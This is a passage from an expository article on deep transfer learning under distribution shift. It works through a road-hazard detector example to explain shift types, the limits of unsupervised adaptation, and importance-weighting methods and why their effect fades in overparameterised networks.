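# Transferring deep networks across distribution shift: instance reweighting, feature mapping, network reuse and adversarial alignment

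## What goes wrong when a network meets new data, and what can be carried over?

Transfer learning is the reuse, on one body of data, of what a machine learning model has learned from another. In deep transfer learning, the model is a deep neural network, a stack of layers with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Good results on those examples predict good results on new ones only if the new ones come from the same probability distribution, and often they don't. Labelling takes time and money, so someone who needs a classifier for one hospital or one stretch of sea may have labelled data only from another. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, describe a fish classifier trained on video from the Mediterranean. Related species in the Indian Ocean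 look different enough that the classifier will most likely fail there until an expert adapts it.

The idea predates modern deep learning by two decades. Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, trace it to work by Pratt and colleagues in 1991.

### Domains and tasks

*A Survey on Deep Transfer Learning* (Tan, Sun et al., 2018) defines a domain $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$ as an input space, such as all colour images of a given size, and a distribution that gives how often each input occurs. It defines a task $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f\}$ as a label space and a function $f$ from inputs to labels. Since the same input can have different labels, $f$ can also be read as a conditional probability, $P(y \mid x)$. Transfer learning uses a source domain and source task to improve the predictive function for a target task, where the domains, the tasks or both differ.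 It is called deep transfer learning when that function is a deep neural network. The source dataset is usually much larger than the target dataset.

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) separates domain from task differently. It defines a domain as a joint distribution $p(x, y)$ over inputs and labels, so a change in the labelling alone creates a new domain. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the choice of definition matters little, but the broader one is more convenient. Under it, the source domain is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, the target domain is the distribution on which the model must work, and distribution shift is any difference between the two.

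### A detector by day and by night

Imagine a network that takes images from road cameras and labels each one "hazard" or "clear". It gets 2% of day images wrong and 20% of night images. Its developers collected their data mostly in working hours, so 90% of the images are day images, and on held-out images from the same collection the error is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%.$$

A city then installs the detector on cameras that run mainly after dark, where only 30% of images are day images:

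$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 14.6\%.$$

The error has nearly quadrupled, and not one weight in the network has changed. Nor was the figure of 3.8% a mistake. It was the correct error rate for the source, and it had little bearing on the target. (The example leaves open why the network does badly at night. If night images were simply too rare in training, there is something to repair. If the camera records too little light to tell a fallen branch from a shadow, no method of transfer will help.)

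Here the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, has changed. If a given image is equally likely to show a hazard whether it comes from the city's footage or the developers' collection, then $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed, and this is covariate shift.

Under label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change, but the images within each class follow the same distribution, so $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. Suppose a much cruder detector registers only whether the road surface has a dark patch. Out of 1,000 source images, 200 show a hazard, and 180 of those have a dark patch; of the 800 clear images, 80 have one. A dark patch therefore means a hazard in 180 cases out of 260, or 69%. On a new road, half the images show hazards, but hazards and clear road look the same as before. Out of 1,000 images there, 450 hazards and 50 clear ones have a dark patch, so a dark patch now means a hazard 90% of the time.

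So label shift alters $p(y \mid x)$ too, but only through the change in class proportions. In conditional shift, the relation between inputs and labels differs independently of those proportions. For example, the city might count standing water as a hazard where the developers' annotators marked it clear, so that identical images carry different labels. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, note that this is also called concept shift or concept drift. They mention a language model trained before 2023 that still favours Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Messi plays for, although the right answer has changed.

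The direction of causation sometimes determines which of these shifts a practitioner faces. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5%. Because diseases cause symptoms, an outbreak changes how many people are ill but not how a diseased lung looks, which is label shift. Assuming covariate shift instead would mean holding the probability of pneumonia given a cough constant during an epidemic, when it may have risen a great deal. Covariate shift fits better where the inputs cause the label. Real data can shift in several ways at once. For example, a camera that moves from summer days to winter nights will probably record different images and more hazards.

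### What the target supplies

It also matters how much labelled data the target has. With plenty of labelled night images, the city could train on those, starting from the old network. With a few dozen, the setting is semi-supervised domain adaptation. With only unlabelled footage, it is unsupervised domain adaptation, and all the labels come from the source.

The classes may also differ. Zhang and Gao distinguish closed-set, open-set and partial cases. In the closed-set case, the source and target share the same classes. In the open-set case, the target has extra classes, such as deer on the road if the source footage had none. In the partial case, the target has only some of the source's classes.

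Researchers use the same terms for different kinds of transfer learning. Redko and colleagues class domain adaptation as "transductive" transfer, which means the same task on different inputs, such as one spam filter for two people's mailboxes. In "inductive" transfer, only the task changes, such as from spotting spam to spotting hoaxes in the same mailbox. In their "unsupervised" transfer, both the task and the inputs change. Iman, Rasheed and Arabnia (2022) use the three terms to describe which data have labels, and by "unsupervised" they mean that neither the source nor the target has any. Unsupervised domain adaptation fits neither definition of unsupervised transfer, because its task stays the same and its source is fully labelled.

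### Cues that hold only in the source

The day and night example assumes that the network's error rates for day and for night stay fixed, and that only the proportion of each changes. A worse problem is that the network may rely on something that stops working entirely in the target domain.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the standard example of a network that recognizes cows by detecting grass, because most cows in its training images stand on grass. Such a network misclassifies a cow on a beach. The hazard detector could fail in the same way if most of the hazard images came from one inspection van whose camera gives everything a faint blue tint. The tint would predict the label very well on source images, including held-out ones, but not on images from the city's cameras.

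*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes the idea exact. Split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part. With $\perp$ for statistical independence, the two parts satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

In words, once the core part is known, the spurious part still adds information about the label during training but not afterwards. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. This definition is slightly narrower than everyday usage, which also covers networks that use grass to recognize cows, even though a clear view of the cow is enough to determine the label and grass adds no further information even in training.

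Networks rely on shortcuts even when the animal is in plain view, partly because ordinary training only minimises error and so picks up any cue that lowers it, as *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) points out. The rest of the explanation seems to be a preference for simple cues. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks still favoured some cues, including colour, and solutions based on the favoured cues were far more abundant among the possible settings of the weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a stronger result from six image tasks, including tissue slides, textiles and galaxy shapes. The networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, meaning coarse variation across the image, although the fine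 detail had more predictive power. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) provides matching theory for a toy problem in which the true label depends on a combination of inputs but a simpler spurious feature is also available. It analyses networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights in small steps on small batches.

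More data does not reliably prevent shortcut learning. Large and varied datasets also contain shortcuts, and both *Invisible Shortcuts* and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* find that general-purpose vision models can be affected. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that the effect is spread through the whole network, so it can't be fixed by removing one layer. Shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core one.

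The tinted camera is a case of conditional shift if we consider whole images, because a tinted image probably shows a hazard in the source but is no more likely than any other image to show one in the target. The relation between an object's shape and its label may still be the same in both domains, so we would want to carry over what the network learns about shape. This is difficult because both shape and tint predict the label in the source data.

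### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Could a clever enough method sort this out from the unlabelled target images? In general it could not, and the argument is short. Take two target domains, A and B, with exactly the same distribution of images and opposite labels: whatever is a hazard in A is clear in B. A method for unsupervised domain adaptation receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Both are the same in the two cases, so the method returns the same classifier $h$. Every image that $h$ gets right in A it gets wrong in B, and therefore

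$$\text{err}_A(h) + \text{err}_B(h) = 1.$$

At least one of the errors is 50% or more, no better than tossing a coin. Collecting more footage doesn't lower this bound, because the extra images are also the same for A and B. Randomizing the method doesn't help either, because the equation holds for each classifier it might return, and so also on average.

The argument also works when only some of the labels differ between A and B. Suppose 40% of the city's images show bright glare on the road, of a kind absent from the source. In A the glare is ice, and in B it is harmless wet paint. On these images alone, the two errors add up to 40 percentage points, so at least one of them is 20 or more. Covariate shift still strictly holds, since A and B both agree with the source on every image that the source contains. For this reason, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled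 Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, add to covariate shift the condition that inputs that occur in the target must also occur in the source.

Even when that condition is met, someone has to decide which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose half of the target images have a dark patch, which the crude detector always flags as a hazard. Under label shift, half of the images are hazards and the detector is wrong on 10% of them. Under covariate shift, 69% of dark patches are still hazards, so in 1,000 images the detector raises about 154 false alarms and misses 14 hazards, an error rate of roughly 17%. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which shift occurred. Garg and colleagues prove the same for a pair of overlapping bell curves. They also show that we can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy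 only if our assumptions uniquely determine $p(y \mid x)$ in the target, so estimating a detector's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best detector.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether three assumptions are enough for adaptation to succeed: covariate shift, similarity between the two input distributions, and the existence of a single classifier, within the class under consideration, that has low error on both domains. If either the similarity or the shared classifier is missing, the other two assumptions do not guarantee success. As Redko and colleagues state the results, in either case, for any method and any sample sizes, some labelling makes the error reach one half with a probability of at least one half. Covariate shift cannot replace either of the other assumptions, and it is redundant when both hold. The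 paper also describes pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, although reweighting the source examples helps a great deal in one and does serious damage in the other.

The tint and the shape are an example of this. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) illustrates the problem with two features, one along each axis of a plane. Even if one of the features has a stable relation to the labels, no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can show whether it is the horizontal or the vertical one, because the two candidate targets differ only in their labels.

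Adaptation can still work, but every method that succeeds relies on an assumption about how source and target are related. That assumption has to come from outside the data or from a few target labels.

### Four families, four assumptions

Tan and colleagues sorted the methods of deep transfer learning into four families by the technique they use, and attached an assumption to each.

Instance-based methods carry over the source examples that resemble the target, giving each a suitable weight in training. This is often an importance weight, the ratio of the example's probability in the target to its probability in the source. For the hazard detector, this means giving the scarce night images more weight. These methods assume that part of the source, properly weighted, can serve as target data. That assumption fails for the glare, because weighting can't supply a kind of image that the source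 lacks.

Mapping-based methods transform source and target images into a new feature space where the two sets look alike, and train one classifier there for both. For example, day and night images differ greatly in brightness, but perhaps much less in the outlines of objects. These methods assume that such a space exists and that training can find it.

Network-based methods carry over weights by copying the early layers, or all the layers, of a network trained on a large source dataset into a new network. Further training on the target data may then adjust them. This assumes that the early layers extract general features, such as edges and textures, that are useful whether the final task involves road hazards or tumours. Tan and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing a neural network to the human brain, which is a weak argument. Experiments on which layers transfer provide better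 support.

Adversarial methods train a second classifier, the domain discriminator, to predict from the features whether an image came from the source or the target. They train the feature extractor to increase the discriminator's error while still separating hazards from clear road. These methods assume that a good representation distinguishes the classes but not the domains.

These categories overlap. Mapping-based and adversarial methods both look for shared features and differ mainly in how they measure the remaining gap between domains. Mapping-based methods use a fixed formula, while adversarial methods use a network trained to tell the domains apart. Tan and colleagues say that most practical applications combine several techniques. A typical combination would start from a pretrained network and then align its features across the domains. Tan and colleagues also left negative transfer,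 in which using the source makes results on the target worse, for further research.

Other surveys divide the field differently. Before 2018 the accepted scheme had three categories, based on how source and target are related. Tan and colleagues credit it to earlier surveys, including one by Pan and Yang from 2010. A year after Tan and colleagues, Zhang and Gao proposed five categories: instance reweighting, feature adaptation, classifier adaptation, deep network adaptation and adversarial adaptation. Iman and colleagues keep four, but group adversarial methods with "relational" ones, which transfer logical rules learned in the source and have little in common with them. The older scheme classifies problems by the source–target relation and the later ones classify techniques, so they do not really compete.

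Applied studies use network reuse far more than the other families. Of 38 applied studies that Iman and colleagues selected from the preceding five years, 21 fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning they trained it further on the target data. Another ten froze the early layers and retrained only the last ones. The sample was hand-picked and favoured practical, reproducible work, but the lead is too large for that alone to explain. Iman and colleagues credit the simplicity of fine-tuning. Another likely reason is that reweighting and alignment need the source examples during adaptation, whereas network reuse needs only the weights and, usually, some target labels. The foundation models that Yang and colleagues survey, large networks pretrained on massive and diverse data, are built for reuse. Developers adapt them to new domains by fine-tuning them, or by putting a few worked examples into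 the input without changing the weights.

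## Can source examples be reweighted to stand in for the target?

Suppose the developers of the hazard detector have 900 labelled day images and 100 labelled night images, but 70% of the images in the city's footage are from night. Instance-based transfer gives each night image more weight in training, and each day image less, so that the weighted collection matches the city's mix of day and night. There is an exact rule for calculating these weights.

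### From target risk to weighted source risk

Write $p_S$ and $p_T$ for the source and target distributions, and $\ell(h(x), y)$ for the loss of a classifier $h$ on one example. Training ought to minimise the target risk, which is the average loss over the target domain. Multiplying and dividing by $p_S$ turns it into an average over the source:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(h(x),y)] = \sum_{x,y} p_T(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p_S(x,y)\,\frac{p_T(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)].$$

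The ratio $w = p_T/p_S$ is the importance weight. For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals. Training then minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$ over the $n$ source examples. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces this procedure to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

The weight gets simpler once we know the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the factor $p(y \mid x)$ cancels and leaves $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so unlabelled target images are enough to estimate it. Under label shift, $p(x \mid y)$ cancels instead and leaves $w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. Under conditional shift, neither factor necessarily cancels, and estimating the weight generally requires labelled target examples.

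The division is defined only where $p_S$ is positive, so the source must cover everything that occurs in the target. Garg and colleagues add this condition to covariate shift. Where it fails, as it does for the glare on the city's roads, the weighted average omits that part of the footage without any warning.

Day and night images do both occur in the source. If they differ only in their proportions, the weights are

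$$w_{\text{day}} = \frac{0.3}{0.9} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad w_{\text{night}} = \frac{0.7}{0.1} = 7.$$

With error rates of 2% by day and 20% at night, the weighted source error is $0.9 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 7 \times 20\% = 14.6\%$. This equals the error rate on the city's cameras, and the developers can calculate it without labelling any city images.

### The price in sample size

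Weighting corrects the average but makes it noisier, because a few examples now carry most of the weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(900 \times \frac{1}{3} + 100 \times 7)^2}{900 \times \frac{1}{9} + 100 \times 49} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{5{,}000} = 200.$$

So 1,000 weighted images give an average about as precise as 200 images from the city would. The formula assumes that the loss varies equally everywhere, which isn't true here because the detector errs mostly at night. Calculated directly, without that assumption, the standard error of the 14.6% figure is 2.8 percentage points. It would be 2.5 points with 200 city images and 1.1 with 1,000.

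The effective size drops quickly as night images get scarcer in the source. If they made up 1% of it, each would need a weight of 70, and the effective size of the 1,000 images would be about 20. If the source had no night images, no weights could make it match the target.

Some of this cost is unavoidable, whatever the method. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, study the prediction of a numerical response from several sources that share the same underlying relation. A source with $n_j$ examples and noise variance $\sigma_j^2$ adds

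$$\frac{n_j}{(1+s_j)\,\sigma_j^2}$$

to their version of the effective sample size, where $s_j$ measures how widely that source's importance weights spread. With a noise variance of 1, 10,000 examples from a distant source with $s_j = 9$ add 1,000, while 2,000 examples from a source just like the target add 2,000. They prove that, in the worst case and up to logarithmic factors, no method can beat the error rate that this total allows.

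Practitioners often accept some bias in return for steadier weights. Kimura and Hino describe two ways to do this. The first flattens the weights by raising them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$, the weights in the example become 0.58 and 2.65, and the effective sample size rises from 200 to about 615. But night images then carry only 34% of the total weight, compared with 70% in the city's mix. The second uses relative weights, $p_T/((1-\lambda)\,p_S + \lambda\,p_T)$, which can never exceed $1/\lambda$. Xu, Xu and colleagues clip the weights, replacing any density ratio above a threshold with the threshold.

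### Estimating the weights from unlabelled images

So far the developers have known the proportions of day and night, and nothing else about the images has differed. Usually they would have only a pile of unlabelled city footage. One way to get weights from it is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the probability that an image $x$ comes from the target is $p_T(x)/(p_S(x)+p_T(x))$, and so

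$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{target} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{target} \mid x)}.$$

For example, suppose a pool of 1,000 source and 1,000 city images contains 800 night images, 700 of them from the city. A good domain classifier gives a night image an 87.5% probability of coming from the city, or odds of 7 to 1. Of the 1,200 day images, 300 come from the city, so the classifier gives a day image a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

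This requires accurate probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than accurate classification. The method can also fail when the classifier separates source from target perfectly. If every city camera stamps a logo in the corner of the image, a network can identify the city's images with certainty, and the estimated weights go to zero for every source image. Although the logo is irrelevant to hazards, the covering condition does fail on raw images, because no source image has a logo.

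Kernel mean matching needs no classifier and solves for the weights directly. Let $\phi(x)$ be a vector of features of an image. The method chooses weights so that the average features of the weighted source match those of the target:

$$\min_{w}\ \left\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i} w_i\,\phi(x_i^S) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j} \phi(x_j^T) \right\|^2, \qquad 0 \le w_i \le B, \qquad \left|\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i w_i - 1\right| \le \epsilon.$$

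Suppose the only feature equals 1 for night images and 0 for day images, and its target average is 0.7. If the weights average exactly 1 and are equal within each group, each night image must have weight 7 and each day image 1/3. The cap $B$ limits the influence of any one example, but $B = 5$ would also limit the night images to half the total weight, below the 0.7 needed to match the target.

Matching one feature leaves the others unmatched, and Kimura and Hino note that matching any finite number of averages may miss the true ratio even with unlimited data. The method avoids this problem by using a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that scores the similarity of two examples and equals the inner product of their feature vectors. Expanding the square above leaves only such inner products, so the computer can match infinitely many features without listing them. The method minimises a distance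 called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

Other estimators minimise other distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the squared error in the ratio. All of them work poorly when the two domains are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a 2020 remedy by Rhodes and colleagues, which builds a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target. Adjacent datasets differ little, so the ratios between them are easier to estimate, and multiplying these together gives the ratio between source and target.

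The weighted risk is an unbiased estimate of the target risk when the weights are exact, but this is not guaranteed when they are estimated. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) notes that no unbiased estimator of the weights is known, though the weighted risk still converges to the target risk if the estimated weights converge to the true ones. The errors may also be systematic. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which several estimates of the weighted risk were consistently below the true target error.

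### Estimating class proportions under label shift

Label shift is much easier, because there is one weight per class. Take a detector that flags 90% of hazards and 20% of clear images in the source. In new footage it flags 34% of images. Under label shift, hazards and clear road each look the same as before, so the detector's two rates still hold. If $\pi$ is the true share of hazards, then

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.34, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{0.34 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 20\%.$$

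Lipton, Wang and Smola, whose pneumonia example illustrated label shift, turned this into a method for any number of classes, called black box shift estimation. It solves $Cw = b$, where entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of source examples that belong to class $j$ and receive prediction $i$, and $b_i$ is the share of target examples that receive prediction $i$. If half of the source images show hazards, the equation is

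$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Hazards get a weight of 0.4, since their share has fallen from 50% to 20%, and clear images get 1.6.

The detector doesn't have to be accurate or give good probabilities. It only has to respond differently to different classes, so that the matrix $C$ is invertible. With $k$ classes, $n$ source examples and $m$ target examples, Lipton and colleagues bound the error of the estimated weights, as Kimura and Hino state it, by

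$$\|\hat{w} - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\lambda_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, which is close to zero for a detector that barely separates the classes. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the measured 34% shifts the estimate of $\pi$ by $1/0.7$, or 1.4 points. If the detector flagged 55% of hazards and 45% of clear images, the same slip would shift it by 10 points.

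The equation still produces an estimate when its assumption is false. Suppose a street has no hazards, but reflections have raised the detector's false-positive rate from 20% to 34%. The detector again flags 34% of images, so the method again estimates that 20% contain hazards.

### When some target images have labels

If the developers have a few labelled city images, they can use the classifier's mistakes to set the weights. TrAdaBoost, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2007, adapts boosting, a technique that trains a series of classifiers and raises the weight of examples that earlier ones got wrong. TrAdaBoost does this for target examples but lowers the weight of misclassified source examples, because a mistake on a source example suggests that it doesn't fit the target.

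In each of $N$ rounds, the method trains a classifier $h_t$ on all the examples with their current weights. It then computes the weighted error $\epsilon_t$ on the target examples alone, which must be below one half, and sets

$$\beta_t = \frac{\epsilon_t}{1-\epsilon_t}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2 \ln n_S / N}}.$$

With labels and predictions equal to 0 or 1, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_i\,\beta^{\,|h_t(x_i)-y_i|} & \text{for source examples,} \\ w_i\,\beta_t^{-|h_t(x_i)-y_i|} & \text{for target examples.} \end{cases}$$

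The final prediction is a vote among the classifiers from the second half of the rounds, each weighted in proportion to $\ln(1/\beta_t)$.

With 1,000 source images and 20 rounds, $\beta$ is about 0.55, so each misclassification reduces a source image's weight by 45%. If the target error is 20%, $\beta_t$ is 0.25, and a misclassified target image counts four times as much in the next round. The city counts puddles as hazards, but the source annotators marked them as clear. As the classifiers learn the city's rule, their predictions for source puddles disagree with the source labels, and after five such rounds a source puddle keeps only 5% of its weight. TrAdaBoost can therefore handle some conditional shift, which cannot be detected from a ratio estimated on unlabelled images.

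It can also discard useful data. A source image's weight can fall but never rise, so a night image that is merely difficult loses influence just as a mislabelled one does. The weights change only when the classifier gets training examples wrong, and deep networks routinely get every one right.

### Why weights fade in networks that fit everything

The same ability to fit every training example weakens importance weights in general. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) starts with a case where weights clearly work, a model too simple for its data. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A large network can be right on every training example, so there may be no trade-off for the weights to affect.

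The argument is exact for a linear classifier whose classes a straight boundary can separate. Let the labels be $+1$ and $-1$, and let $m_i = y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i/\|\theta\|$ be the margin of example $i$, its distance from the boundary on the correct side. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a confidently correct example contributes approximately

$$w_i\,e^{-\|\theta\| m_i} = e^{\log w_i - \|\theta\| m_i}.$$

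Once every example is on the correct side, making $\theta$ longer always lowers the loss, so gradient descent lengthens it indefinitely while $\log w_i$ stays fixed. If one example has margin 1 and weight 1, and another has margin 1.5 and weight 256, the two contribute equally when $\|\theta\|$ reaches about 11, because $\log 256$ is about 5.5 and the margins differ by 0.5. When $\|\theta\|$ reaches 30, the heavily weighted example contributes less than a ten-thousandth as much as the other.

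As training continues, the boundary comes to depend only on the examples nearest to it. Soudry and colleagues proved that it converges to the solution of a hard-margin support vector machine, which is the boundary whose distance to the nearest examples is as large as possible. That solution depends only on where the examples lie, so weighting an example by 256, or copying it 256 times, does not change it.

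Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary deep networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. They then measured what share of test images each network labelled as dogs. Early in training, the share followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, no clear relation remained. The networks even agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which remove some noise, so the comparison is slightly generous.)

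The effect of the weights also faded on text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the effect took more than 100 epochs to fade, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Early stopping therefore preserves the effect of weighting, and much everyday fine-tuning does this unintentionally. But the strength of the correction then depends on when training stops. In a ten-class version of the experiment with simulated label shift, weighting improved test accuracy at first, but the benefit wore off as training continued.

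L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored part of the effect. We would expect this from the argument, since the penalty stops $\|\theta\|$ from growing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit $\|\theta\|$ and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect in a residual network, and the effect vanished when it was removed. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why, since the last layer's weights still grew large.

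Subsampling did change the predictions. Removing part of one class from the training set made the network predict the other class more often, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. This fits the argument too, because deleting examples changes where the remaining ones lie. But subsampling wastes data. To match the city's mix, the developers would keep all 100 night images and only 43 of the 900 day images. The total of 143 is smaller than the effective sample of 200 that weighting would give if it worked.

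The correct label for an image doesn't depend on its weight, so the same classifier may have been best in every run, which could explain why the weights had little effect. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels so that the classes overlapped. The network still fitted every label, and the weights still had little effect.

### How much the fading matters

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a theory for these observations. For linear classifiers on separable data, they bound the distance from the max-margin solution after $t$ steps by a quantity proportional to

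$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, $M$ limits how extreme the weights are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ compares the weights with $p^*$, which is concentrated on the examples nearest the final boundary. The weights don't change the solution that training converges to, but putting more weight on examples near the boundary makes it converge faster. The $\log t$ also explains why the effect of the weights takes hundreds of epochs to fade. On data that a linear classifier can't separate, the weights do help determine the final solution. For neural networks that separate their data, Xu and colleagues prove that, as regularisation shrinks to zero, any bounded weights lead to the same margin.

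They also bound the target error of a network by the sum of two main terms: the importance-weighted share of source examples with a margin below some $\gamma$, and a complexity term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 + 1}{n}},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the target and source inputs. The quantity $\chi^2 + 1$ equals the average squared importance weight, which is 5 in the day and night example. So the square root is $\sqrt{5/1{,}000} = \sqrt{1/200}$, and the effective sample size of 200 appears again. It appears whether or not the developers use weights in training, because it reflects how far apart the domains are. Xu and colleagues add a caution about L2 regularisation and early stopping: both keep the weights effective, but they also change the margins, so the target error need not improve.

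An independent replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), supports the main finding. Cat and dog classifiers trained with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 converged to similar predictions by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting when the classes were balanced, but not when one class outnumbered the other, which is when people most want it. Weighting did help on a small two-dimensional dataset with a 10:1 imbalance, where a small neural network separated the classes almost perfectly. Vo's test of covariate shift is largely uninformative because all the networks, weighted or not, scored about 50.3% at telling animals from vehicles, which is chance level on a normally easy task.

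Whether it does harm when the effect of the example weights fades depends on the shift. Under covariate shift, the right label for a given image is the same in both domains, so a network flexible enough to represent the true relation is already trained toward the right answer without weights. If the detector errs at night because it was trained on only 100 night images, counting each one seven times adds no information. Under label shift, the right prediction for a given image differs between domains, and a network unaffected by the example weights still gives the source's answer.

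The developers can instead correct the network's output without changing its training, because Bayes' rule makes $p_T(y \mid x)$ proportional to $w(y)\,p_S(y \mid x)$. In the earlier label-shift example, hazards rose from 20% to 50% of images, which gives weights of 2.5 for hazards and 0.625 for clear road. In the source, a dark patch meant a hazard with probability 69%. Multiplying 69% by 2.5 and 31% by 0.625, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives 90%, the correct probability for the new road. The correction relies on accurate source probabilities, but networks that have fitted every training label tend to be overconfident.

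### Estimating weights while the network trains

Weights are hard to estimate from raw images, as the logo example showed, so it makes sense to use a network's features instead. But Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, point out that this is circular. Good weights require good features, which come from a trained classifier, and training the classifier requires the weights. Using features from a network trained without weights avoids the circularity, but those features carry the source's bias.

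Dynamic importance weighting alternates between estimating weights and training the network. It needs a small set of labelled target examples. For each small batch, the method runs source and target examples through the current network and records their losses. It then uses kernel mean matching to find weights under which the source losses match the target losses, and trains the network for one step with those weights.

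The gains were large when the shift came from wrong labels. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong and 1,000 clean examples available, dynamic weighting reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for weights from a fixed, pretrained network and 44.3% for weights from the raw data. The gains were slight when class proportions changed. Fang and colleagues made two of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, 200 times rarer than the rest in training. Accuracy was 79.1% without weights, 80.2% with the true weights and 81.4% with dynamic ones. When the two classes were 100 times rarer, accuracy was 83.5% without weights and 83.3% with the true weights. The results varied by one or two points between runs, so these are near ties.

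Even the true weights barely help, which agrees with Byrd and Lipton. The success with wrong labels is probably compatible with this, because the theory of Xu, Ye and Ruan covers weights that stay above some positive minimum. A mislabelled image has an unusually high loss that no clean target image matches, so its weight can drop almost to zero, which is nearly the same as deleting the image. Dynamic weighting may work here for the same reason that subsampling does.

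The method was slow because it solved a full optimisation problem for every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a few small updates, typically one, starting from each example's previous weight. On Fashion-MNIST with changed class proportions, this gave about the same accuracy in roughly a third of the time. The speedup also made it feasible to train on ImageNet, a 1,000-class dataset on which the original method could not finish. With 40% of the training labels wrong, the best variant reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% without weights. It used 20,000 correctly labelled images, and training on those alone gave 11.6%. A city with only unlabelled footage could not use either version in this form.

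### Weights in a learned low-dimensional space

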